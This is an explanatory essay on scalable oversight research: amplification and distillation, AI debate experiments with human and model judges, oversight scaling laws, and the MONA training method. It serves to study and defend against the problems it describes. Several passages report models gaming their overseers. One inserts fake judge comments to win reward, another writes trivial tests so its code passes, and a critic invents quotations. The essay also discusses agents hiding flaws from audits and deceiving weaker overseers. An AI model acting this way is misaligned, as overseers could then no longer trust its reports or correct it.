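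Developers can't tell from ratings alone which Arthur they have trained. The two agents act alike where Hugh is right, and the one that copies him gets the higher rating where he is wrong. The developers need cases where they know the truth independently of Hugh, such as positions that a strong chess program has solved. They can collect thousands of such cases in chess, but very few for 30-year energy plans.

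## Can approval-directed systems raise their own overseer step by step?

Nobody can ask an idealized Hugh for his opinion, so Christiano also looked for ways to improve the real one. His bootstrapping proposal starts with an existing weak agent, which can oversee a slightly smarter one if it has plenty of time to think. That agent can then oversee a smarter one. Christiano expects this to continue until technology, rather than the overseer, limits how intelligent the agents are. Each agent would still be limited by its overseer's judgment, but that limit would rise with each step.

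### An induction in two steps

The argument works like a mathematical proof by induction. The first agent, Arthur₀, is weak enough for Hugh to oversee alone, and it does what he would approve of. Now suppose the same is true of some later agent, Arthurₙ. Hugh judges better with many copies of Arthurₙ helping him than he does alone, so together they can train a somewhat more capable Arthurₙ₊₁ that also does what they would approve of. If this step always works, every agent in the chain behaves as well as the first. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critic's post, writes the recursion as

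$$A_{n+1} = \text{Distill}(\text{Amplify}(H, A_n))$$

Amplification makes the overseer more capable by giving him time and assistants, but it also makes him slow and expensive. Distillation trains a single fast agent to do what the slow team would do or approve of. Hubinger (2020) distinguishes training on imitation from training on approval in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. In imitative amplification, a model M learns to copy the answers of a human who can consult M. In approval-based amplification, which is closer to Christiano's original design, M learns to maximize that human's approval.

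Christiano noticed that the definition of an approval-directed agent almost includes this step-by-step process. Suppose the rating of an action by the agent, Arthur, is whatever the overseer, Hugh, would say if asked, and Hugh may consult a copy of Arthur before he answers. That copy also follows the ratings of a Hugh who can consult Arthur, and so on. In practice, Hugh would rate a random sample of Arthur's proposals, and a model would learn from his ratings. Arthur's advice isn't much use at first, but it improves as the ratings accumulate, so Hugh is better informed when he gives later ratings.

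### One cycle with a long report

Suppose Arthur₀ can reliably review ten pages at a time, and Hugh has to review a 300-page report on a proposed dam. He gives each of 30 copies of Arthur₀ a different ten pages and asks for half a page on what those pages claim, what the claims depend on, and what looks wrong. The notes come to 15 pages, which he can read in under an hour. One copy reports that the cost estimate relies on the river flow given in chapter 2, and another reports that chapter 2 lowers an earlier flow figure. Neither copy saw both passages, but Hugh spots the possible conflict and sends more copies to check which figure the estimate uses. After three hours, he has a better review than he could have written alone in that time.

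Distillation trains Arthur₁ to do the same job without the team. Arthur₁ reads a whole report and proposes a review in about a minute. For a random sample of these reviews, Hugh and his copies do their own three-hour review and then rate Arthur₁'s, marking it down if it missed the problem with the river flow. Arthur₁ doesn't have to follow the team's steps, and it may find a problem that the team would have missed but can confirm once Arthur₁ has pointed it out.

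Distillation loses some quality. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes each cycle as two steps forward and one step back. If amplification multiplies the length of report an agent can handle by 30, and distillation then loses two thirds of that, the full cycle still multiplies the length by 10.

| Cycle | Each assistant can review | Hugh with 30 assistants can review | The newly trained agent can review |
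|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 pages | 300 pages | 100 pages |
| 2 | 100 pages | 3,000 pages | 1,000 pages |
| 3 | 1,000 pages | 30,000 pages | 10,000 pages |

By the third cycle, the team can review material that would take Hugh most of a year to read at 100 pages a day. But he still reads only 15 pages of notes, so he relies more on his assistants with each cycle.

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested the loop on algorithmic problems. They built the training signal only by combining solutions to easier subproblems, with no external reward, and their system learned complex behaviors efficiently. These problems are a favorable case because they often divide neatly into smaller ones.

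### Staying ahead of the new agent

Each cycle depends on the amplified overseer being more capable than the agent it trains. In the table, Hugh's team can handle 300 pages when Arthur₁ can handle 100, so the team should be able to check anything Arthur₁ does. Zhu argues that such a team could recognize any plan by the new agent to subvert it. Thorough checks take a lot of work, so the team does them at random and heavily penalizes any subversion it finds.

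Suppose ratings normally run from 0 to 1, and a review that hides a flaw in Arthur's work earns 0.05 more than an honest review if nobody audits it. If the team audits one review in 100 and catches the flaw in 90% of audits, hiding it lowers Arthur's expected rating only if the penalty is more than about 5.5. If the team catches the flaw in only 9% of audits, the penalty has to be more than about 55. Harsh penalties can make up for rare audits, but they can't deter hiding flaws that the team can never find.

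Hubinger points out two ways for the overseer to lose its advantage. First, a trained model may become stronger than the team it learned from if it finds a more compact way to do the team's work, which it must do to some extent to be practical to run. Second, hiding things may be easier than finding them, in which case a weaker agent can deceive a stronger overseer.

### Knowing what the agent knows

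A smarter overseer can still lack information the agent has. Suppose Arthur₁ copied its paragraph on flood risk from an old review of a different dam. Hugh's team has never seen the old review and rates the paragraph highly. Christiano calls this the informed oversight problem, in which the overseer has to find out everything the agent knows about how good its proposed action is.

Yudkowsky gives a more alarming example in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). A developer asks for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and gets one that also makes the computer's memory send out cellphone signals. The developer can easily confirm that the program solves the cube, but that test would not detect the signals.

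Christiano would give the smarter overseer access to the agent's thinking. For example, the agent could share its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, with a second model that explains its actions. Zhu compares this to a boss who questions an employee about a report and penalizes unclear answers as well as bad work. An employee who lied about how he reached his conclusions would struggle to answer consistently. Zhu accepts that nothing guarantees honest explanations, and says that getting understandable accounts of an AI's thinking is a major open problem. Christiano told Yudkowsky that he would largely give up hope for his approach if someone convinced him that informed oversight was impossible.

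### Keeping good intentions

A team can also go wrong when all its members mean well. In Zhu's example, an operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of agents suggests increasing the number of views, and another group, which does not know the purpose, does this by counting every view three times. Hugh's dam review could fail the same way if he asked for "the number of problems in each chapter" and his assistants, eager to help, listed every typo.

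Zhu describes two ways to protect a team of assistants. One is to combine unreliable answers into reliable ones. If each assistant is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of 15 will be right 99.6% of the time. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and voting helps much less when they do. The other is to reduce the number of inputs that make the whole team behave unpredictably, such as a strangely compelling argument. Zhu lists amplifying agents without introducing new failures among the most important open problems in Christiano's program.

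### How errors compound

Small risks accumulate over the chain. Suppose each round has a 98% chance of preserving what matters, failures are independent, and later rounds never repair them. The chance that the chain is still intact is about 82% after 10 rounds (0.98¹⁰) and 36% after 50. For a 90% chance of getting through 50 rounds, each round would need a success rate of about 99.8%.

Taking fewer rounds doesn't necessarily help, because each agent then has to oversee a successor much more capable than itself. Engels and colleagues (2025) study this trade-off in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* and derive the best number of rounds. They call such a chain of overseers nested scalable oversight and treat each round as a game between a weaker guard and a stronger opponent. They measured how well models of different abilities oversee one another in four games, including a debate and a search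 for hidden flaws in code. Some of the games favored the overseer and others favored its opponent.

According to *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a later paper that draws on this work, chains succeeded less than 52% of the time against systems 400 Elo points above the first overseer. Elo is the chess rating system, and a player with a 400-point advantage should score about ten points in every eleven games. Games are a crude stand-in for training a successor, and the overseers couldn't spend weeks examining an opponent. Still, the estimate makes it hard to assume that each round will succeed 98% of the time.

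### Why Christiano expects correction

The calculation with 0.98 assumes that nothing repairs a mistake. Christiano rejects this assumption in *Corrigibility* (2017). He calls an agent corrigible if it helps people notice and correct its mistakes, stay informed about its behavior, and keep control of it. He argues that a corrigible agent with a slightly distorted idea of what Hugh wants still knows that Hugh would like the distortion removed. So when it helps train its successor, it tries to pass on Hugh's preferences, not its own faulty version of them.

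Christiano compares this process to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a misstep leads back toward the path, rather than along a balance beam. Suppose each round has a 2% chance of introducing an error, and each later round has a 50% chance of repairing it. The system would then have about a 96% chance of being sound, however many rounds it ran. But if one error in ten also removed the agent's willingness to accept correction, the chance of at least one such error within 50 rounds would be about 10%. Repairing ordinary errors therefore reduces the problem to avoiding the ones that remove this willingness.

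Christiano thinks these errors are avoidable because the relevant preferences are easy to predict. An agent needs only a rough understanding of people to know that Hugh doesn't want it to lie to him or ignore the off switch, and smarter agents should predict this better. He concedes that an agent that must learn corrigibility can fail on unusual inputs, so corrigibility alone isn't enough to prevent such failures.

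Wei Dai, a longtime critic of the proposal, won $5,000 in *Prize for probable problems*, a contest for objections to it, for a post and discussion about the difficulty of learning corrigibility in small pieces. An assistant that sees only ten pages may be unable to tell whether its task works for or against the user. Yudkowsky worries that a principle that keeps a weak AI well behaved might have extreme results when a much smarter AI applies it. Christiano discusses this worry in his post and replies that corrigibility would shape how the agent reasons, rather than being a rule that it looks up and reinterprets.

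### Can many small reasoners understand something that none of them does?

Yudkowsky's main objection is that the team may not understand its own work. He calls such a team a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about an English speaker in a room who follows rules for handling Chinese symbols. The room as a whole answers questions in Chinese, though the person inside doesn't understand the language. Yudkowsky imagines a vast number of assistants who each work for a day and pass messages along, and none of them sees all of the work. If this system comes to understand something that none of its members does, their good intentions can't govern how the system uses that understanding.

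In his example, the assistants start the day knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. He asks how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, an advanced method for training neural networks that has no simple everyday analogy. They could carry out the instructions for running a smarter AI, one symbol at a time, but then the smarter AI would do the thinking and nobody would be overseeing it.

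Christiano agrees that well-meaning parts can make up a harmful whole. He argues that particular kinds of optimization make systems harmful, and that developers can start with weak agents that don't optimize in these ways and combine them without introducing such optimization. He attributes the rest of the disagreement to different intuitions about how far intellectual work can be broken into pieces, and suggests testing those intuitions on simple tasks.

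Zhu defends the idea that small pieces are enough with a calculation about Fermat's last theorem. Suppose that someone with an IQ of 180 who knows only arithmetic could prove it in 2,000 years, and that the proof takes 100 times as long for each 20-point drop in IQ. Then someone with an IQ of 120 could prove it in 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion years.

The calculation assumes that slower thinkers always reach the answer eventually, which is much of what Yudkowsky doubts. It also describes one person who remembers everything, while the assistants have to pass on what they have learned in notes. To address this, Zhu proposes a shared memory, with the assistants working like ants in a colony. This would help them accumulate knowledge, but an ant doesn't understand what its colony is doing, so the proposal does little to answer Yudkowsky's worry about control. Dividing the work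 doesn't speed up every task either, because some steps can't begin until the previous one is finished.

Hugh's dam review avoids these problems at first, because the conflict over the river flow fits into two sentences that Hugh understands. After several cycles, the review becomes more like Yudkowsky's bureaucracy. Hugh then reads a 15-page summary of 30,000 pages, and any conflict that takes more than a few sentences to explain may never reach him.

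Yudkowsky also compares the loop with AlphaGo, which trained a network to anticipate the results of its own longer searches. The rules of Go determine who won, which provided an outside check on whether the system was improving. Hugh's team has no such check and has to rely on its own opinion after further thought. Yudkowsky concludes that amplification works only if the original agent could become very smart by thinking for long enough. Christiano accepts that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time, but he expects people to reach good enough answers eventually.

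Bootstrapping could therefore raise the ceiling from Hugh's judgment after a few hours to something like his judgment after centuries of assisted thought. An agent at the end of the chain could correct mistakes Hugh makes today, but not those he would still make after all that reflection. Every agent in the chain would inherit those mistakes.

### What approval does to the chain

Hubinger's objection is about what the process becomes with unlimited training. He explains that with imitation it becomes an enormous tree of people who answer questions by consulting other people, who consult others in turn. Christiano calls this HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". Its members are all human, so developers have some idea of what they would do and can choose people they trust.

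Approval-based training produces a tree in which humans and models alternate. The newest model maximizes the approval of a human who consults an older model, which maximized the approval of a human who consulted an even older one, and so on. Showing that this tree is safe would require predicting the behavior of many different approval-maximizing models. Hubinger thinks safety would be difficult to guarantee, especially since the models might game the ratings. Christiano's Arthur would in principle have no reason to game them, but training on Hugh's actual ratings can still reward deception that Hugh doesn't notice.

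Hubinger mentions a way to get back to a tree made only of people. Before seeing the model's answer, Hugh could decide what he would have done, then rate the answer by how close it came. This would remove most of the incentive for persuasive nonsense, but it would also penalize answers better than Hugh's own. He would lose the main advantage of approval over imitation, which is that he can recognize good ideas he wouldn't have had.

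Hubinger doesn't claim that imitation produces the more capable system. Approval-maximizing models might contribute arguments that no human would have thought of, or bad arguments that sound convincing. Developers will notice bad ideas that fail quickly, but if the ideas take years to fail, as a mistaken flood assessment might, approval-based training will look better than it is.

In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes raises a more basic doubt about these algorithms, known together as iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). He thinks AIs built this way would never be powerful enough to matter much in a world with superintelligent AI, and would at most be part of the background, as search engines are. A commenter replies that GPT‑5.4 Pro has probably solved an open problem from the FrontierMath benchmark, and so doubts that IDA-like agents must stay weak.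 But the result is weak support for amplification, because leading developers also rely heavily on outcome-based training.

### Bootstrapping in current AI training

Preference training already includes something like one distillation step, because the reward model is a fast stand-in for slower human judges. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, goes further by having a model give feedback based on written principles. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites it as evidence that such principles can partly replace continuous human judgment. Constitutional AI mostly lets developers apply human judgment on a larger scale, and it improves the overseer only where the model applies the principles better than a person would.

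Recursive reward modeling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, is closer to Christiano's chain. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes it as using successively more capable reward models to help train increasingly powerful systems. Engels and colleagues group it with two proposals from 2025, Anthropic's recursive oversight and hierarchical supervision. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) still presents iterated amplification as a way to build a training signal for a hard question from answers to easier ones. These papers show that researchers still take the idea seriously, but they aren't evidence that any laboratory has run a long chain in which each agent helps oversee the next.

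Anthropic's automated researchers, described in the previous section, did part of the work that such a chain would require. But they relied on a score computed from correct answers, and people had to disqualify the entries that exploited that score. A chain that had moved beyond human judgment would have to train successors without those answers and catch any cheating itself.

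## Do people with AI assistance judge better in experiments?

Christiano's induction assumes that Hugh judges better with AI assistants than without them. Researchers can test this assumption without building a chain of agents. They take a judge who lacks some knowledge or ability, ask him to evaluate answers with and without help, and score his verdicts against the truth.

### Setting up a judge who can be wrong

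These experiments need questions whose answers the researchers know and the judge doesn't. Some studies hide information from the judge, who might answer questions about a story that only the assistants have read. Others pick a less able judge, such as a layperson evaluating specialist claims or a small model evaluating a larger one. Others plant a flaw in a piece of work and count how often judges find it. When non-experts use a model to try to match experts, researchers call the design sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between the two groups'.

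The result also depends on the baseline. A common one is consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. This resembles ordinary preference training, where the rater sees only the model's own case for its work. In many studies, researchers assign the consultant an answer to defend, even if it is wrong, which can make consultancy look worse than it would be in practice. In "open" consultancy, the consultant defends its own answer.

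### Written critiques

The simplest kind of help is a list of possible flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, an OpenAI study, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) gave people a passage and a summary of one aspect of it, and asked them to list every fault they could find in the summary. Some also saw eight critiques written by a model, which they could use, edit or ignore. They found about 50% more faults than people without the critiques and didn't take much longer. When the summaries were also written by the model, they found at least one fault in 78% of them, compared with 54% without help.

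To check whether people were simply accepting bad complaints, the researchers had writers produce misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to spot, and record the flaw. Reviewers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it. The writers considered 73% of the unassisted complaints valid and 71% of the assisted ones, so the additional complaints were about as good as the rest. Hugh would do much better with this kind of help, but he would still miss more than half of the planted flaws.

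In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT‑4 family, to critique computer code in ways that people rated highly. Contractors planted subtle bugs in programs written by ChatGPT, and were asked to choose bugs that an AI critic missed at least once in three attempts. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than other contractors who reviewed the same programs, even though those reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

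CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and raised trivial objections much more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone. They reported fewer nonexistent bugs than it did, but more than contractors working without it. The researchers could make CriticGPT more cautious, but it then missed more real bugs.

Invented flaws do more harm when real ones are rare. Suppose a critic complains about 80% of flawed programs and 30% of sound ones. If half of Arthur's programs are flawed, a complaint is right 73% of the time. If one program in 20 is flawed, a complaint is right only 12% of the time. If Hugh believed every complaint, he would throw away 30% of Arthur's good programs. He therefore has to check the complaints, which he can usually do for a short piece of code. McAleese and colleagues didn't test bugs that are spread over many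 lines and hard to explain.

CriticGPT also critiqued answers from ChatGPT's training data, including tasks other than code, that a rater had already called flawless. When it reported a problem, reviewers agreed in 24% of cases that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second reviewers working without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison favors CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. Still, it found real problems that the ordinary rating process had missed.

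Saunders and colleagues also looked at whether models point out all the flaws they can detect. They compared how well a model could tell flawed summaries from sound ones with how well it could say what was wrong. Larger models wrote better critiques, but they found no clear sign that critiquing was catching up with detection. This is a small, measurable case of Christiano's informed oversight problem, since the assistant has information about the work that the overseer lacks.

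### Debate, and what the judge can already see

A critic that knows of a flaw may not mention it. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, which gives the critic a reason to point it out. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or weaker model decides who wins. If it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie, the debater defending the truth has the advantage, even if the judge couldn't have worked out the answer alone.

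Two studies from 2024 came to different conclusions about whether debate between AI models helps a judge. Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a passage that the judge couldn't read. Debate between stronger models helped weaker judges, and judges became more accurate when the researchers optimized the debaters to be more persuasive. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind included tasks in mathematics, programming and logic where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. On these tasks, debate didn't consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone.

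Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's advantage in the hidden-passage experiments weakens when the judge can read the passage. Some of the gain therefore seems to come from debaters finding evidence for the judge, not from helping him reason about it. In the dam example, a debater who quotes the lower river flow from chapter 2 helps Hugh if he hasn't read that chapter. The quotation helps much less if he has read it but doesn't know enough hydrology to see why the lower flow matters.

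Elasky and colleagues then tested debate without hiding any information from the judge. A stronger model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic based on the same model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In three of five pairings of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with debate than with open consultancy, on a 100-point measure that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. In the other two pairings, debate made no difference. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers.

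Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge mostly summarized the critic's opinion without testing it. The gap in problem-solving ability was a much weaker predictor of success. In one successful pairing, the judge could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles alone, while the stronger model solved 62.5%. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings.

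A full debate with rebuttals was no better than a single critique. In the successful pairings, the two led to the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Hugh could then use a single critique, which would take much less effort, at least when he only needs a verdict on one piece of work.

### People as judges

Most of the recent debate experiments use models as judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used both 507 people and a range of models. Each question offered two statements about a lesser-known scientific or technological development, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft, and only one statement was true. The judges chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

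| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT‑5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT‑4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B (a small open model) | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The debate group improved by 16 points to 57.6%, while people who questioned a single consultant went from 51% to 49%. The debate group's improvement is less impressive than it looks because they started below the 50% expected from guessing. They would have gained almost nine points on average if they had ignored the debate and guessed again. With about 90 people in the group, the margin of error around 57.6% is about ten points, so the final score isn't clearly above chance.

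The study's other results are more encouraging. When Carro and colleagues combined small groups' judgments in a confidence-weighted vote, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. More confident people were also right more often. Of the people who read debates about the question they were judging, 61% were right afterward, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Hugh could therefore act on the verdicts he feels sure of and treat the rest as undecided, although he would settle fewer questions the more confidence he required.

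An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found a smaller gain on a more contested subject. People judged factual claims about COVID‑19 before and after getting help from AI. Debate improved their accuracy by 6.9%, and consultancy lowered it by 1.3%.

Most models in the table started at around 85% accuracy or higher, so the debates could add less. Gemma 3 started lower, and its accuracy after reading the debates was about at chance. It probably couldn't check the arguments well enough to benefit from them. That would fit the condition Elasky and colleagues describe, but Carro and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

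### Debate during training

Better verdicts are most useful to an approval-directed agent if they also lead to better training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this on competition-style mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is preference training with a model as the rater. They trained a model about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

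In the ordinary version, the judge read a solution and gave eight separate verdicts on whether its final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favor. In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic that argued against the solution. If six of the eight verdicts favored the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge by inserting text that looked like the judge's own comments. By 30% of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of its solutions. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, the same over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters most when developers have no correct answers to check against, because they can't tell when to stop training.

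Debate raised the peak only slightly, from 72.6% for the ordinary version to 74.7%. Training on correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The ordinary and debate versions both ended up solving more problems than the judge could alone, so the judge was good enough to train a solver better than itself. Debate mostly kept the solver from later learning to exploit the judge.

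The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long arguments. Without a length limit, it won almost every debate by writing long critiques. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with a limit of up to 150 words, but they think debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge by default unless developers restrict the players. In one version, the researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway because it was rewarded only for verdicts against the solver.

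When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy nearly back to the level reached with the stronger judge. Rebuttals may therefore help judges who can't check a critique themselves, though they made no difference to the better judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiments.

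### How much stronger can the AI be?

These studies each had a different gap between judge and debater, which makes it hard to say when help stops working. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, the study of chains of overseers discussed in the previous section, puts the gap on a common scale. It measures a model's general ability by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. It also gives each model separate ratings for playing the overseer and the opponent in each of four games. If the overseer's rating in a game is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, then

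$$P(\text{overseer wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

The study's main idea is that a model's rating at a game stays flat while the model is too weak to really play, rises linearly with general ability after that, and levels off once the model has mastered the game. The slope of the rise can differ between overseers and opponents, so general progress may favor either side. In a game about hiding flaws in code, opponents gained more from greater ability than overseers did. In debate, judges improved with general ability while the debaters' rating stayed about the same, perhaps because a stronger debater also faces a stronger rival. This makes debate one of the more promising games for overseers.

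Even so, debate didn't do well across a wide gap. The previous section's figure of under 52% for an AI 400 points above the first overseer is the 51.7% estimated for this game. A judge who tossed a coin would win half the debates, so almost none of the advantage was left. The other three games had success rates between 9.4% and 13.5%, but these aren't directly comparable, because an overseer who played at random would almost never win those games.

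The estimates extrapolate from straight lines fitted to the researchers' data, and the opponents were models told to deceive rather than trained to deceive, so I wouldn't treat 400 points as a cutoff for human judges.

The results from the logic puzzles suggest that a judge can benefit from a much stronger critic if he can check its specific claims, but may gain nothing even from a critic close to his own level if he can't.

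### When help makes judgment worse

Help can also lower a judge's accuracy. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 84% to 77% after it questioned a consultant. In one of Elasky and colleagues' unsuccessful pairings of judge and critic, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Its overall score barely changed, but it did much less of the checking that makes a critic useful.

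Discussion among judges can also reduce accuracy. Carro and colleagues put three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel and gave some of them a false belief about the topic. When the panel had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. When no consensus was required, judges in the minority gave up a correct view 26% of the time and a wrong view only 18% of the time. Panels that mixed different models showed the opposite pattern.

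People who supervise automated systems have similar weaknesses, according to research reviewed in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026). They tend to accept even wrong suggestions from a system (automation bias), and they are more likely to agree with a suggestion if they see it before forming their own view. Those who have to approve one step after another stop paying close attention. Over time they can also lose the skills they need to notice mistakes, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation.

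Mitchell and colleagues offer an argument, not a new experiment, but there is a gap in the evidence on debate where their concern applies. Each person in Carro and colleagues' study judged only one debate. Hugh might judge thousands, with assistants who are usually right, and the experiments don't show how carefully he would read the thousandth. He could partly protect himself by recording his own view before seeing the assistant's, and by reviewing some work without help to stay in practice.

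A person with AI help can also do worse than the AI would alone. In the COVID‑19 study, models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs judged claims correctly 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves. The CriticGPT teams, by contrast, were as thorough as the model alone and made fewer false complaints, because the contractors understood the code well enough to throw out bad ones.

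### From known answers to work nobody can check

When AI assistance helped in these experiments, it usually raised judges' scores by 7 to 20 points, but the judges were still wrong much of the time. The researchers could measure this only because they already had the answers. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one on subjective questions than in mathematics. Elasky and colleagues likewise call it a hypothesis that their result carries over to tasks such as designing experiments.

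The conditions under which help works may carry over. Before relying on a critic, developers can test whether it is better than Hugh at spotting errors and whether Hugh checks what it says. They can plant flaws to test this even when nobody knows how good the work is overall. Suppose they insert 20 errors into the 300-page dam report, and Hugh's team finds nine. The team would then probably miss about half of the errors of that kind, whether or not the rest of the report is sound.

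The method is limited by the quality of the planted errors. McAleese and colleagues found that the bugs their contractors inserted were more severe and harder for people to find than the ones ChatGPT produced naturally. An AI trying to deceive its overseer might make mistakes that no contractor would think of. In a 30-year energy plan, developers could easily plant a wrong cost figure, but to plant a strategic mistake they would have to know which strategies are mistaken.

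## What is lost if the agent may follow only strategies its overseer understands?

Even with good assistants, Hugh will probably meet strategies he can't evaluate. Developers can also train Arthur so that it has no reason to learn such strategies. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), the method from Farquhar and colleagues mentioned in the first section, is designed to do this, and it is probably the closest thing yet to a working approval-directed agent. In a post about the work, Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies people can evaluate to the area under a spotlight at night. Scalable oversight tries to widen that area, while MONA tries to give the agent no incentive to leave it. As a result, the agent won't learn excellent strategies outside the area either.

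### How MONA works

An ordinary reinforcement learner in state s_i picks the action a_i that maximizes

$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The sum covers later rewards until the task ends at step T, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much they count. The agent learns long-range plans because of this sum. If a strange move leads to a large reward 50 steps later, training makes that move more likely, whether or not anyone knows why it works.

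MONA drops the sum and puts the overseer's judgment in its place:

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward, and r^A is the overseer's advance estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The optimization is myopic because later rewards don't affect the current action, but r^A includes the action's expected later effects.

Suppose Arthur sacrifices a knight and wins the game 20 moves later. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the win makes him more likely to play the sacrifice again. Under MONA, the win doesn't have this effect, and Arthur learns to play the sacrifice only if Hugh looks at the board and thinks the move is promising. Arthur can still learn long plans, as long as Hugh sees the point of each step.

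The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behavior the designers wouldn't want. It is multi-step if it needs at least two steps that earn the reward only in combination, such as switching off a log today to hide a mistake tomorrow. Hugh only has to see the first step as less useful than ordinary work, even if he doesn't recognize it as part of a trick. This differs from the critics and debaters of the previous section, which help only if somebody notices the flaw.

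Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards when it chooses an action. It still has an incentive to make the current action look good, so MONA doesn't prevent single-step reward hacking. Examples include sycophancy, since a flattering answer earns its reward at once, and the mathematics solver that wrote fake comments from the judge in Kenton and colleagues' debate training experiments. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are easier to detect because a single step gives the agent fewer options, but this works only if developers choose steps small enough to evaluate.

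On Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast AXRP, David Lindner, one of MONA's designers, said he would pick the longest step in which the model couldn't cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. He considers ordinary preference training a form of MONA because developers usually optimize one response at a time. For an agent that works on a research task all day, he suggests judging its approach after an hour instead of rating only the final result.

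### Programs and loans

Researchers tested MONA in environments where an agent could cheat over several steps. Two of these environments had two steps and used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In those two, MONA and the training method it was compared with received the same rewards, so they differed only in whether later rewards influenced earlier actions.

In the programming environment, the model wrote ten tests for a problem and then a program to solve it. A second model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but was not told to check whether the tests covered the whole problem. The reward for the program depended mainly on how many of the model's own tests it passed. Because the model was already good at such problems, the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer, which left it room to improve.

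The ordinary agent earned the higher reward in training but did worse on held-out tests. After about 500 training steps, when asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list.

Filan asked why the MONA agent didn't also write trivial tests, since those were correct too. Lindner thinks the second model probably rated more thorough tests higher, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. If Hugh rated trivial and thorough tests the same, MONA would not push the agent toward either, and the result would depend on how the agent behaved before training. MONA can work with a poor overseer, but he has to rate the honest step at least slightly higher.

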